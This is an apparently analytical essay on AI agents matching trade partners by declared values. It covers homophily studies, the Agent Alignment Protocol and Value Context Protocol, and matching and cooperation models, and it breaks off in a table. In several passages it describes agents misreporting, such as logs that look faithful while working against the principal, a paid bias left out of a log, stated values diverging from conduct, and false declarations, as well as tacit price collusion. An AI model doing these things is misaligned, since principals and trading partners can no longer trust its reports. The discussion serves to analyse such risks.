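# Assortative matching of AI agents by declared values and its effects on agent ecosystems

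## What it means for AI agents to choose partners by declared values

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that acts for a person or organisation (its *principal*) by searching, writing messages, negotiating and paying. Where agents represent both sides of a deal, each needs a way to choose whom to deal with. Besides price and quality, an agent can consider a potential partner's *declared values*, the published list of values the partner claims to follow, which may or may not guide its behaviour. The agent can compare that list with its own before the two do any business (a *compatibility check*). Some agents might weigh a poor fit against a good price, while others might apply a *hard filter*, refusing every partner that fails the check, whatever terms it offers. When enough agents choose partners this way, those with similar declared values deal with each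 other more often than they would by chance, a pattern called *assortative matching*.

Agents that shop for people reached a mass market in 2026. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) quotes Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, who attributes "a bit of a turning point" to the sudden popularity of personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. In the purchases Roberts describes, though, the agent mostly deals with a retailer or a public office rather than another agent with its own principal.

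Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long classified market among 69 of the company's employees in December 2025, is a well-documented case of trade with agents on both sides. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the instructions for that employee's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and made offers on the company's Slack without human approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. The set-up had no step in which agents published values, so it provides evidence about trade between agents but not about matching by declared values. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which agents for customers and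 agents for businesses choose whom to transact with.

Agents may come to do more with one another than buy and sell. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a longer-term vision in which agents delegate work to one another, review one another's work and negotiate with other agent systems. Each of these activities also involves choosing a partner.

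### A market of 100 agents

Suppose 100 agents trade in one marketplace. Seventy declare "privacy first", meaning they disclose nothing about a deal or its parties beyond what the deal requires. The other thirty declare "openness first", meaning they publish the terms of every deal and expect their partners to do the same. The two declarations conflict at least over whether to publish a deal's terms.

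Even if agents in this market chose partners at random, many pairs would share a declaration. A privacy-first agent has 69 of its own kind among the other 99, so it would pick one about 70 percent of the time. For an openness-first agent the figure is 29 out of 99, or about 29 percent. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,850 share a declaration, which is 58 percent. Matching is assortative only to the extent that it exceeds these figures, so finding that more than half of all deals join agents with the same declaration is not enough to show it.

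### Homophily

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined "homophily" in a 1954 essay on friendship, defining it as a tendency for friendships to form between people who are alike in some designated respect. In *Homophily*, Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues (2019) re-examined the archives of the study behind the essay, a survey of a public housing project in Pittsburgh that began in 1947. Lazarsfeld and Merton sorted residents into liberals, illiberals and an ambivalent middle by their answers to two of the survey's questions: whether Black and white people should live together in housing projects, and whether they got along in this one.

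The evidence for homophily was weaker than the term's later popularity would suggest. Liberals made up 34 percent of the white residents, and 45 percent of their friendships were with other liberals. Illiberals made up 21 percent, and 24 percent of their friendships were with other illiberals, which is hardly more than chance. Ambivalent residents were more clearly overrepresented among illiberals' friends, making up 45 percent of the white population but 56 percent of those friendships. Lazarsfeld and Merton left out the Black residents, about half the project, because 88 percent of them had given liberal answers and too few others remained for comparison. In an earlier, unpublished manuscript from 1949, Merton, Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda insisted that homophily was "not a fixed tendency" but the result of particular social conditions. Later users of the term dropped this caution,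 and Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021) complain in *Living In/difference; or, How to Imagine Ambivalent Networks* that network science now simply presumes that similarity breeds connection.

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), the standard review of the field, defines homophily as the principle that contact between similar people occurs at a higher rate than contact between dissimilar people. The definition doesn't require that people be friends or want similar partners. The review also uses Lazarsfeld and Merton's 1954 distinction between *status homophily*, which is based on social position, such as race, sex, age, religion, education or occupation, and *value homophily*, which is based on values, attitudes and beliefs.

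For AI agents, the developer, model family and platform are roughly analogous to status, and matching by declared values is an attempt at value homophily. Status homophily and value homophily are hard to distinguish in people. McPherson and colleagues report that adults tend to associate with others who share their politics, but that it is unclear whether politics or some associated characteristic is the cause. The same problem would arise in the marketplace if one developer shipped all its agents with "privacy first" as the default declaration. Agents that sorted by declaration would then also sort by developer, and nobody could tell from the records of their deals which of the two mattered.

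Some value homophily among people is also an illusion. Friends assume they agree because they don't discuss the subjects on which they differ. A two-word declaration allows a similar mistake because it leaves out nearly everything.

### Choice and opportunity

*Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009) separates two reasons why people deal mostly with others like themselves. *Induced homophily*, or homophily by opportunity, is the level that random mixing within groups would produce, given who belongs to which group. *Choice homophily* is whatever exceeds that level. In the paper's example, high school teachers in the United States are disproportionately women and investment bankers disproportionately men, so women would mostly deal with women at school and men with men at the bank even if nobody in either job cared about the sex of their colleagues.

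Suppose the 100 agents are split between two platforms, one for medical supplies with 55 privacy-first and 5 openness-first agents, and one for software with 15 and 25. Each agent picks partners at random on its own platform and makes as many deals as every other agent. Although no agent refuses a partner, about 80 percent of privacy-first agents' deals are with each other, compared with 70 percent if all 100 agents were matched at random. For openness-first agents, the share is about 52 percent instead of 29.

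Suppose next that the records show privacy-first agents dealing with each other 90 percent of the time. Kossinets and Watts's definition would attribute 80 of those percentage points to opportunity and 10 to choice. McPherson and colleagues would instead call 70 points *baseline homophily*, the amount that the make-up of the whole population would produce, and the other 20 *inbreeding homophily*. The second term sounds like preference, but it also includes the effect of the platforms.

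Opportunity and choice also reinforce each other. Kossinets and Watts studied more than seven million e-mails exchanged by 30,396 students, teachers and staff at an American university over an academic year. Highly similar pairs formed new ties at an above-average rate. But people formed new ties overwhelmingly with friends of friends or members of the same groups, and earlier choices had helped determine who those people were. Kossinets and Watts conclude that, over many rounds, even a modest preference for similar others can produce a striking degree of similarity between connected people.

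That mechanism doesn't depend on the parties being human. A principal might choose a platform because agents whose declared values it likes already trade there, so some of the sorting would happen before any compatibility check. Agents should be easier to study than students in one respect, because a hard filter can record each refusal, while there is no record when a student never writes to somebody. The filter's record would still omit every potential partner the agent never encountered.

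Partners can also become more alike after they pair up. Studies that followed teenagers over time found that this explained less of the similarity between friends than their choice of each other did. It's not obvious that the finding carries over to AI agents, because a declaration is a few lines of text, and a principal who sees which declared values attract business can rewrite it in a minute.

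### Compatible values need not be the same values

Two agents can pass a compatibility check without declaring the same values. mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)*, an open-source format for such declarations, has one field for the values an agent declares and another for the values it conflicts with. An agent that declares "fast delivery" shares no value with a privacy-first agent or an openness-first agent, but it conflicts with neither.

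A compatibility check sorts a market into groups only where the conflicts are between those groups. If the privacy-first agents objected only to hidden fees, every openness-first agent with plain prices would pass, and the market would mix at random despite the two declarations. A few fast-delivery agents could also connect two groups that refuse to deal with each other, by buying from one and selling to the other. Compatibility depends on the deal too, since two agents that could never agree on the sale of a customer database might have no difficulty trading a used bicycle.

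### Five kinds of similarity

Two agents can be alike in their declared values, the values that actually guide them, their group label, the model they run on, or the decisions they make. People easily confuse these kinds of similarity, but agents can have any one of them without the others.

An agent's declared values can differ from its actual ones. Suppose two agents both declare "privacy first", but the principal of one has instructed it to sell contact lists if the price is good. A compatibility check will not catch this because the declarations match. mnemom warns users that its check does not verify that agents hold their declared values or will act on them. Some claims are easier to test. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, compares what agents claim and do with recorded ownership, the condition of the item and commitments already made. Records can exist for such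 facts about goods and promises, but there is no similar record of what an agent values.

A group label is a name or badge that other agents can see, such as a maker's brand or membership of a trading club. It may reflect something about the agent, or an experimenter may have assigned it at random. *Diagon* (2026), an experimental labour market for AI agents, studies label and character in separate conditions. In one, each agent learns which model family its trading partner belongs to. In another, prompts make agents honest, adversarial or collaborative. Findings from the first condition concern family labels, and applying them to values would require further argument.

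Agents built on the same model do not necessarily have the same aims. Every agent in Project Deal was a Claude model, yet one employee wanted an agent that would come across as "nice and not a haggler" and another told theirs to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". By contrast, in the AI Village, a long-running project that Kozobarich observed, 27 agents built on models from several developers pursue shared goals.

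One can't infer an agent's results from its instructions. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of Claude Opus 4.5. An agent on Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65. An agent on Haiku, acting for the same owner with the same wishes, sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on the price once Anthropic had allowed for higher asking prices. This null result comes from 69 volunteers in one office, so it is weak evidence that instructions never matter.

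These distinctions matter because the expected effects of matching depend on different kinds of similarity. The expected benefit is that agents with the same values can trust each other more easily, which requires their declared values to be close to their actual ones. Matching may also cause three harms. The market may separate into groups that rarely trade with each other, which requires only a declaration or label to sort by. Agents may become worse at catching each other's errors if those that match also run on the same model or reason in the same way. And sellers that make similar decisions may find it easier to keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, which economists call *tacit collusion*.

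## How agents publish their values and check compatibility

Existing protocols let an agent use software tools (MCP), negotiate tasks with other agents (A2A), and authorise payments (AP2). None of them covers what an agent values, so mnemom designed the Agent Alignment Protocol. It consists of an *alignment card* on which an agent declares its values and limits, a log of the agent's decisions, and a compatibility check.

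### The alignment card

The card is a short structured file. In mnemom's example, a shopping agent that acts for a human declares three values: "principal benefit", "transparency" and "minimal data". A separate "conflicts_with" field lists what the agent objects to, in this case deceptive marketing and hidden fees.

Much of the card is about the agent's actions. The example agent may search, compare and recommend on its own. It must refer any purchase worth more than 100 to its principal, and it may never share credentials or sign up for services. It also commits to keeping its decision log for 90 days and answering queries about it.

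These limits are much easier to test than the values. An investigator can establish whether an agent shared a password, but "transparency" doesn't specify what the agent must reveal or to whom. An agent also doesn't have to meet any conditions to have a card. A developer creates one by typing a single command followed by a list of values.

The example's conflict list may not catch hidden fees, because few sellers would list them among their values. If the check looks for one agent's objections among the other agent's declared values, a seller that hides its fees will pass. A conflict list is more useful against values that agents willingly declare, such as "openness first" in the marketplace of 100 agents.

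### The decision log

Each log entry records one decision. In mnemom's example, the shopping agent scores two products 0.85 and 0.72 and recommends the first. The entry shows that the agent marked the second down because it was sponsored content, and that it was applying the values "principal benefit" and "transparency". It also shows that the agent considered whether to consult its principal and concluded that it didn't need to just to make a recommendation.

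Verification software then compares the entry with the agent's card. It checks whether the agent stayed within its permitted actions, consulted its principal when the card required it, applied its declared values, and avoided forbidden actions. It also scores, from 0 to 1, how closely the entry resembles the card in meaning. An entry that passes the other tests but scores below 0.50 triggers a warning. The software can also check a series of recent entries and raise an alert if the agent's behaviour is drifting from its card.

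All of this depends on a log that the agent's own software produces. An agent whose developer took money to favour the first product could record the same two scores and the same explanation, and leave out the payment. mnemom acknowledges that an agent "can produce perfect traces while acting against its principal's interests". The log also samples only decision points, so it may miss significant reasoning between them.

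### The compatibility check

An agent can attach its alignment card to the profile it already publishes under A2A, where potential partners can find it. The compatibility check takes the two agents' cards and a description of the task, and returns whether the agents are compatible, a score, and a list of any conflicts. It does not use the agents' decision logs, so an agent that has repeatedly broken its commitments could get the same result as one that has always kept them. A potential partner would have to query the log separately to see the difference.

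In mnemom's sample code, two agents proceed with the task if they are compatible. If they aren't, the suggested next step is to refer the conflict to their principals or negotiate a narrower task. The protocol therefore doesn't require a hard filter, although a developer could easily make one by replacing that step with a refusal.

mnemom's README, the project's introductory document, names the score but gives neither the formula behind it nor the threshold for compatibility. Those choices matter a great deal, as two simple rules can illustrate. They are examples for comparison and do not describe mnemom's software:

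- *Overlap rule:* divide the number of values that both agents declare by the number of different values that appear on either card.
- *Conflict rule:* start at 1 and subtract 0.25 for every declared value that the other agent objects to.

Suppose the shopping agent adds "open terms" to its conflict list because its principal doesn't want anybody to publish the terms of their deals. It then compares its card with the cards of three sellers, whose own conflict lists are empty.

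| Seller | Declared values | Overlap rule | Conflict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | principal benefit, transparency, fast delivery | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | fast delivery | 0 ÷ 4 = 0.00 | 1.00 |
| C | principal benefit, transparency, minimal data, open terms | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |

Seller C declares all three of the shopping agent's values and one that the agent objects to, so the overlap rule ranks C first and the conflict rule ranks it last. At a threshold of 0.7, the overlap rule would admit only C, while the conflict rule would admit all three sellers. At 0.8, the overlap rule would exclude all three, while the conflict rule would exclude only C. A principal who knew only that the agent checks values could not tell which sellers it was turning away.

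### What happens when silence is neutral

Under the conflict rule, a value that an agent doesn't mention has no effect on its score. Seller B gets a perfect score while declaring almost nothing, and a seller with a blank card would get one too. Declaring a value can lower an agent's score but never raise it, so a seller that wants as many customers as possible should declare nothing that anybody might object to. It can do this without lying, though it may also have reasons to lie.

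In the marketplace of 100 agents, suppose the 70 privacy-first agents refuse every partner that declares "openness first". Each of them then has 69 potential partners. If 20 of the 30 openness-first agents delete their declaration but keep publishing the terms of every deal, each privacy-first agent has 89 potential partners, and 20 of them, or about 22 percent, would publish the terms it wants kept private. Refusals would become less frequent, and an observer might conclude that the two groups were getting along better.

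The same reasoning applies to objections. If a conflict on either card lowers the score for both agents, an agent loses potential partners every time it adds to its own conflict list. Principals who care more about the volume of business than about values would keep both lists short. The agents that still declared a controversial value would mostly be those whose principals cared enough to lose business over it, so the remaining declarations might be more sincere than before. But most agents' cards would reveal very little.

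The overlap rule penalises silence, but it also penalises harmless values that the other agent doesn't share. Seller A would score 0.67 instead of 0.50 if it deleted "fast delivery", which the shopping agent doesn't object to. Agents would therefore have a reason to drop harmless values that few others share and copy the popular ones. The rule also measures similarity rather than compatibility, so it would keep apart many agents that could trade without difficulty.

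A check could avoid some of this by treating silence as missing information. It would report that seller B's views on publishing terms are unknown, and the shopping agent could ask. That would take longer, and the agent would still have to rely on B's answer.

### Signed constitutions

The organisation Creed Space publishes the Value Context Protocol (VCP), which is stricter, at least in principle, about agents that don't declare their values. In Creed Space's *The VCP Credo*, dated March 2026, Nell Watson describes agents that carry a *constitution*, a machine-readable declaration of the values and constraints that govern their behaviour. Two agents can show each other their constitutions before they deal, and an agent that withholds its constitution "can be refused service". A personal agent could read a business agent's values in milliseconds, much as a person might read a company's privacy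 policy.

VCP would give agents a standard document to ask for, but each agent or its principal would decide whether to insist on it. Watson argues for insisting on it but doesn't report a test of the practice. The threat of refusal also applies only to agents that disclose nothing, so an agent would still have an incentive to say little and could comply by disclosing a constitution that avoids every contentious subject.

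A VCP constitution can contain much more than a list of values. One example in Creed Space's *Core concepts* is a rule against recommending anything above the user's budget. The rule has a weight of 0.9, applies when the user has marked their budget as limited, and has an exception for users who explicitly ask for premium options. Such detail gives a potential partner a much better idea of what the agent will do than the words "principal benefit" would, but it also makes comparison harder. Two agents might have the same budget rule with different exceptions, and someone has to decide whether that counts as agreement.

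VCP summarises a constitution in a short code. The code "N5+F+E", for instance, gives an interaction style, a level of strictness and two areas of application. Creed Space's *Module 2* compares these codes to film age ratings, which tell viewers what to expect without showing them the film. Many constitutions can share one code, so agents that matched by code would sort themselves into broad categories and might miss a rule that mattered for a deal. To establish that two constitutions are identical, an agent has to compare their *content hashes*, which are fingerprints computed from the full text.

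Issuers distribute constitutions in bundles signed with a private cryptographic key, and the receiving application checks each signature against its list of trusted keys. The sample code in Creed Space's *Getting started* rejects any bundle that fails this check, so its text never reaches the language model. This protects against forgery and tampering. For example, a seller couldn't pass off its own constitution as one signed by a respected consumer group, as long as the group kept its key safe.

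VCP could be used to match partners, but much of the protocol is designed to give services information about users without revealing private reasons. In an example from Creed Space's *What is VCP?*, a music service learns that a user has a noise restriction but not that the user's walls are thin. Between trading agents, the same approach would let a principal impose a condition without explaining it, though the partner would have less evidence for judging whether the condition was sincere.

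VCP also connects declarations to behaviour more directly through *deterministic hooks*, which are fixed checks that an application can run before or after the model does its work. The model can't skip them. A hook might remove anything that looks like a US social security number from a message. Creed Space considers this a stronger control than instructions in a prompt, but warns that a hook works only if every relevant request passes through it and the application handles failures properly. A trading partner would generally have no way to see whether these conditions were met.

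### Released software and evidence of use

Published software implements the main functions of the Agent Alignment Protocol. The parts of VCP vary in how finished they are, and those that bear most directly on trade between agents are the least finished.

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| AAP card, decision log, verification and compatibility check | Released for Python and TypeScript |
| VCP signed bundles and signature verification | Released for Python and Rust in version 4.2.0, September 2026 |
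| VCP record of verifications and privacy filtering | Released for Python, without signed entries or a tamper-evident chain |
| VCP messages between agents | Draft specification |
| VCP check of each economic action against the principal's mandate and values | Draft specification, absent from version 4.2.0 |

In a demonstration in Creed Space's *Pick a story*, one procurement agent hands work to another, along with information about values. This isn't evidence that VCP works in a real market, and Creed Space's *Use and legal notices* (2026) warns against treating the demonstrations as proof of fitness for production. Creed Space released its packages without independent review. Its evidence that different implementations follow the protocol correctly comes from the programme that wrote them, so nobody outside that programme has yet shown that two independently built agents would understand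 each other's constitutions.

There is little public evidence that the Agent Alignment Protocol has been adopted. Ecosyste.ms' *@mnemom/agent-alignment-protocol*, a record of the TypeScript package from early 2026, lists twelve releases in about three weeks. The project's GitHub page had no stars or forks, but the package was less than a month old at the time, and a company could use it without starring or forking the project. Pkg Stats' *@mnemom/agent-alignment-protocol* lists a later version, 0.6.2, so development continued. These records show that somebody was maintaining the software, but not that any agents were using it to choose partners.

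### What a passed check leaves open

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement may still be false, and Creed Space notes that a signature does not show "that anyone followed it". If a seller signs a promise never to resell customer data and resells it the next day, the signature remains valid. It helps only if somebody discovers the breach. The seller then can't easily deny having made the promise, and a customer or regulator could use the signature as evidence.

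A signature also covers only the document, not the model that reads it. Two agents could carry the same constitution, with the same content hash, and behave differently because one runs on a more capable model. In Anthropic's market, the stronger model got the same owner a better price for the same bicycle than the weaker model did. That difference was in bargaining skill, but models could plausibly also differ in how they interpret a rule.

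Even honest declarations can mislead, because agents can use the same word for different values. The shopping agent might use "transparency" to mean telling its principal about every option it considered, while a seller might use it to mean publishing every sale. A check that compared only the words would count this as agreement, even though the shopping agent listed publishing every sale as an objection under "open terms". The same check would miss an agreement if one agent declared "minimal data" and another declared "privacy first", but both terms committed them to the same conduct.

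Two agents can both declare "principal benefit" and mean the same thing by it, yet serve different principals whose interests conflict. If a buyer's agent is committed to a low price and a seller's agent to a high one, the overlap rule would still reward them for sharing this value. Some shared values, such as honesty towards everyone, give each agent grounds to trust the other, but loyalty to one's own principal gives the partner grounds for caution, at least about the price.

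A more detailed constitution reduces these ambiguities but does not remove them. Under the rule against exceeding a user's budget, an agent must still decide whether delivery charges count and whether "something nice for my mother" is a request for a premium option. Agents could compare how they would each handle a few sample cases before dealing. Their answers would be predictions about their own conduct, so the comparison's usefulness would depend on how well a language model's statements about its values predict what it does.

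### Stated values and actual behaviour

Researchers have measured this kind of gap in four language models, two proprietary and two open-weight. They used 4,941 scenarios from five domains in which someone seeks advice. In one task, each model stated which values it favoured in a scenario. In the other two, it wrote a dialogue for the scenario, either straight away or after reasoning about the situation. The researchers then compared the values the model had endorsed with those that appeared in what it wrote.

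The study measured how often, and by how much, the values a model endorsed differed from those it expressed in dialogue. It also tracked individual values across tasks to see which survived, which the model suppressed, and which emerged in the dialogue without having been endorsed. The mismatch was systematic and occurred even when models were not instructed to deceive.

In most of the models, dialogues written after reasoning matched the models' endorsed values less well than dialogues written without reasoning first. Reasoning also often introduced further conflicts. This matters for the decision log as well as the card, because a log entry includes the agent's account of why it chose an option and which values it applied. That account may be plausible and still be a poor guide to what the agent went on to do.

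Unlike agents in a market, the models in the experiment wrote dialogues and had no money or goods at stake. They endorsed values in answer to a question about a particular scenario, whereas a principal may write an agent's card without asking the model anything. An agent might follow a written constitution more faithfully than the preferences it reports when asked, particularly if hooks enforce some of the rules. But a seller's agent might follow its declared values less faithfully than a model giving advice, since it has more reasons to depart from them. Measuring the gap between declared values and behavior in trade would require comparing agents' cards with independent records of their deals.

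## Why matching on values can pay, and how false declarations undo the gain

A principal might want its agent matched with one that has similar values for two reasons: the two agents may get more done together, and each may be less likely to cheat the other. Economists have worked out fairly exact conditions for both, mostly with models of marriages, merchants, and populations of cooperators and cheats. The second reason holds only if agents can tell who shares their values, and a declaration is poor evidence of that when an agent with different values could make it just as easily.

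### When sorting produces the most

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Marriage*, asked which pairing of men and women would maximize total household output, including things like meals and companionship. The answer depends on how the partners' traits combine. For example, more education for either partner raises output. If raising both partners' education adds more than the sum of the two separate gains, the traits are complements, and pairing like with like gives the highest total. If it adds less, the traits are substitutes, and pairing unlike partners gives the highest total. In symbols, likes should pair when ∂²Z/∂A₁∂A₂ is positive, where Z is the pair's output and A₁ and A₂ are the partners' traits. With only two kinds of agent, A and B, likes should pair if an A–A pair and a B–B pair together produce more than two A–B pairs.

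Some values look like complements. Two privacy-first agents don't have to negotiate over what to publish, but they would if one of them wanted openness. Other values look like substitutes. An agent that puts speed first and one that puts thoroughness first might divide a job well, with one drafting and the other checking. Becker's example of substitutes is dominance and deference, where dominant people tend to marry deferential ones.

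The fact that likes pair up doesn't show that the pairing is productive. Becker's theory predicted that high earners would marry low earners, because a household gains most when the partner who gives up less pay does more of the work at home. Among white couples in which both worked, however, the partial correlation between the spouses' wages was +0.32. Becker found this "troublesome" and suggested that the sample, which left out wives without jobs, had hidden a negative correlation. He may be right, but the couples had sorted by wage either way, and that alone couldn't show whether the sorting was efficient.

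### A stable market that wastes output

Two As paired together earn 5 each, and two Bs earn 4 each. In a mixed pair, the A earns 4 and the B earns 6. With two As and two Bs, sorting yields 18 in total and mixing yields 20, so by Becker's test these agents should mix.

If the agents choose their own partners, As will pair with As and Bs with Bs. Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, call a set of pairs unstable if two people who are not together would both prefer each other to their current partners. The sorted pairs are stable because, although each B would prefer an A, no A will give up 5 to earn 4. Two mixed pairs are unstable because the As can leave and earn 5 with each other.

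A payment changes this. If B pays A 1.5, A ends up with 5.5 and B with 4.5, and both do better than they would with their own kind. Any payment between 1 and 2 would work. The mixed pairs are now stable too, because the two As earn 11 between them and could make only 10 together. In practice, the payment would usually take the form of a lower price or faster delivery.

A hard filter forbids that deal, whether B offers 1.5 or 15. These four agents lose 2 out of a possible 20.

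A's principal might reply that 5.5 earned from a B is worth less to them than 5 earned from an A, because they don't want to do business with people who hold B's values. That preference is coherent and can be counted as part of the payoff. But each mixed pair produces 10, while matching its members with their own kind would produce an average of 9 per pair, so sorting is worthwhile only if the two principals together would give up more than 1 to avoid the deal. A hard filter suits a principal who would refuse the deal whatever the payoff. Other principals would do better to tell the agent how much a poor fit matters to them and let it weigh the offer.

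All this assumes that partners can divide the proceeds as they like. Becker also considered what happens when they can't. In one example, two men and two women can form households with these outputs:

| | Woman 1 | Woman 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Man 2 | 9 | 7 |

The highest total output is 8 + 7 = 15. But if every couple must split its output equally, man 2 and woman 1 choose each other because they produce 9 together. The other two produce 4, so the total falls to 13. With free bargaining, man 2 and woman 1 could earn 5 each in the arrangement that produces 15, and their combined 10 is more than the 9 they could share as a couple.

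Becker maintained that his analysis did "not presuppose transferable utilities". *Gary Becker's contribution to the economics of matching and marriage* calls that claim technically incorrect, since shares that add up to a fixed total are what economists mean by the term. The assumption matters because agents can't always compensate each other. On a platform that fixes prices, B cannot pay A 1.5, and a principal may not accept money at all for some losses, such as the exposure of a patient's records.

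### Does a stable matching always exist?

Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists in a market with two sides, such as buyers' agents and sellers' agents, by describing a procedure that finds one. Each buyer's agent asks its favourite seller. Each seller puts the best request so far on hold and rejects the others, and the rejected agents ask their next choice until no requests are left to make. If a buyer's agent still prefers some other seller to the one it has, it must have asked that seller earlier and lost to a buyer the seller liked more, so that seller has no reason to switch.

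A stable matching can still be unfair. The procedure gives the side that makes the proposals the best result it could get in any stable matching, and in one of Gale and Shapley's examples every man gets his first choice while every woman gets her last. Stability also allows hard filters. A college may exclude applicants it would never admit, even if places stay empty, and the result is stable given those refusals, however much harm they do.

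Agents that delegate work to one another form a single pool, where a stable pairing may not exist. Gale and Shapley imagine four boys who must share two rooms. The first boy's favorite is the second, the second's is the third, the third's is the first, and all three rank the fourth last. Whoever rooms with the fourth boy wants to leave, and one of the other two would always leave his own roommate to join him, so no pairing is stable.

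Ranking by similarity avoids this circle, at least if a pair's score is the same in both directions and there are no ties. The two agents with the highest score in the market choose each other and have no reason to part. The same is then true of the highest-scoring pair among the remaining agents, and so on. A market that sorts by a compatibility score may therefore reach stable pairings more easily than one where agents weigh many things, but it ignores whatever the score leaves out.

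### How assortment sustains cooperation

In many deals each agent can help the other at some cost to itself, for instance by guarding the other's data carefully, and can save the cost if it doesn't mind cheating. Let helping cost c and give the partner a larger benefit g. Two agents that both help earn g − c each, and two that don't earn nothing. An agent that accepts help without returning it earns g, while its partner loses c. This is a prisoner's dilemma: whatever the partner does, each agent is better off by c if it doesn't help. (Cooperation here means helping one's partner in a deal. Cooperation among rival sellers is a different matter and a good deal less welcome to customers.)

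In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Bergstrom studied populations in which each member either always cooperates or always defects, and the type that earns more multiplies faster. AI agents don't reproduce, but principals who copy the instructions of successful agents would create much the same selection pressure.

The crucial quantity is the *assortment index*, a, which is a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, sets out the algebra. Call the first chance p and the second q. A cooperator receives g with probability p and always pays c, so it earns pg − c on average. A defector earns qg. The difference is (p − q)g − c, or ag − c, and cooperators do better exactly when

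a · g > c.

If partners meet at random, p equals q, a is zero, and defectors earn c more per deal than cooperators. Suppose the cost of helping, c, is 1 and the benefit of being helped, g, is 3. Cooperators then earn more than defectors only if a exceeds one third. If 70 percent of cooperators' deals are with cooperators (p) and 30 percent of defectors' deals are (q), a is 0.4, and cooperators earn 1.1 per deal while defectors earn 0.9. Cooperators do better because they are matched with other cooperators more often, not because they have become cleverer or more vigilant.

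Choosing among several candidates can produce the necessary assortment quickly. In *Positive and negative selective assortment* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, 2025), an agent looks at k potential partners and picks one of its own type if it can. When a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator finds another with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ. If half the population cooperates, that probability is 50 percent with one candidate, 75 percent with two and 87.5 percent with three. The model requires that agents can observe a candidate's strategy, or something closely correlated with it. A published list of values may not be closely correlated with conduct, because language models' stated values can diverge far from what they do.

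### Which preferences partner choice favours

Bergstrom's agents have fixed behaviour. In 2013, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked what *preferences* would evolve at a given degree of assortment. Their answer was a type they called *homo moralis*, which gives some weight to its own payoff and the rest to its Kantian payoff, meaning what it would earn if its partner acted as it does. The type succeeds when the Kantian weight equals the degree of assortment. In the helping game, let k be the Kantian weight. Helping lowers the agent's own payoff by c, which has weight 1 − k, and raises its Kantian payoff from 0 to g − c, which has weight k. The weighted sum is kg − c, so the agent helps when kg exceeds c. When k equals a, this is Bergstrom's condition again.

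Alger and Weibull took the degree of assortment as given. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let agents choose their partners, so assortment results from the agents' preferences. In one of their games, a pair does best when one partner takes a role worth 8 and the other a role worth 2. Two selfish agents both try to take the role worth 8 and get 3 each. Agents that care only about the pair's total do better with each other, but they don't mind who gets which role, so another type can repeatedly leave them with the one worth 2.

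Two kinds of preference avoid both problems when all agents can see each other's preferences. *Morally constrained selfish* agents first insist on the highest total, then seek the largest share for themselves. *Parochial efficient* agents place no value on dealing with any other type, and want only the highest total when dealing with each other. Both kinds average at least 5 in this game, half the most that any pair can make, so no rival type can average more.

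An earlier version, Wang and Wu (2025), stated the conclusion more simply, that partner choice favours preferences that combine homophily with efficiency. When types are visible, even mild homophily is enough, meaning that agents get some extra satisfaction from being matched with their own kind. The revision makes homophily look less essential, because morally constrained selfish agents don't value their own kind in itself. It also contains an example in which two types that prefer each other survive together. Agents of each type cooperate with the other type but would defect against their own, and no small group of newcomers can displace the two types.

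Hidden preferences change the result. In another of Wang and Wu's games, the good role is worth 4 and the poor one 2, and if both partners insist on the good role they get nothing. A morally constrained selfish agent in the poor role could propose taking turns to an agent with the same public label, which would give each an average of 3. But some agents with that label are of another type and will take the good role every time, leaving the proposer with an average of 1. If 40 percent are sincere, the proposal is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 the agent already gets, so it stays with its current partner. A parochial efficient agent in the same position gets no satisfaction from its current partner, so it leaves for any chance of meeting its own kind. Wang and Wu prove that the parochial type keeps its advantage in every such game when preferences are hidden, while the morally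 constrained type can lose it.

This is the best theoretical case for something like a hard filter, since parochial agents refuse any terms an outsider offers. I would be cautious about applying it to agent markets, though, for a reason the A and B example shows.

In Wang and Wu's model, every pair plays the same game, so two agents of the same kind can always reach the highest total and lose nothing by refusing outsiders. By contrast, two Bs can't make more than 8, so they give up a gain if they refuse As. The model also compares stable outcomes, in which everyone correctly understands who deals with whom and how, and the public labels reflect anything that conduct has revealed. If an agent quietly resold its partners' data, the reselling would not show up in its label.

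### What false declarations do to the assortment index

Suppose a share x of all agents cooperate and say so, while a share f of the defectors falsely declare themselves cooperators and the rest declare themselves defectors. Everyone deals only with agents that make the same declaration. Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation*, discusses this kind of voluntary matching with informative but imperfect signals, and Sobkowicz gives a general formula that covers this case.

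The declared cooperators consist of x real ones and f(1 − x) impostors, so a cooperator's chance of meeting another is x / (x + f(1 − x)). An impostor has the same chance. A defector that admits what it is has none, so the average for all defectors is f times as large. Subtracting one from the other gives

a = (1 − f)x / (x + f(1 − x)).

With half the agents cooperating, c = 1 and g = 3, average earnings per deal are as follows.

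| Share of defectors that lie (f) | Assortment index (a) | Cooperator | Impostor | Average defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 (for the first to try) | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
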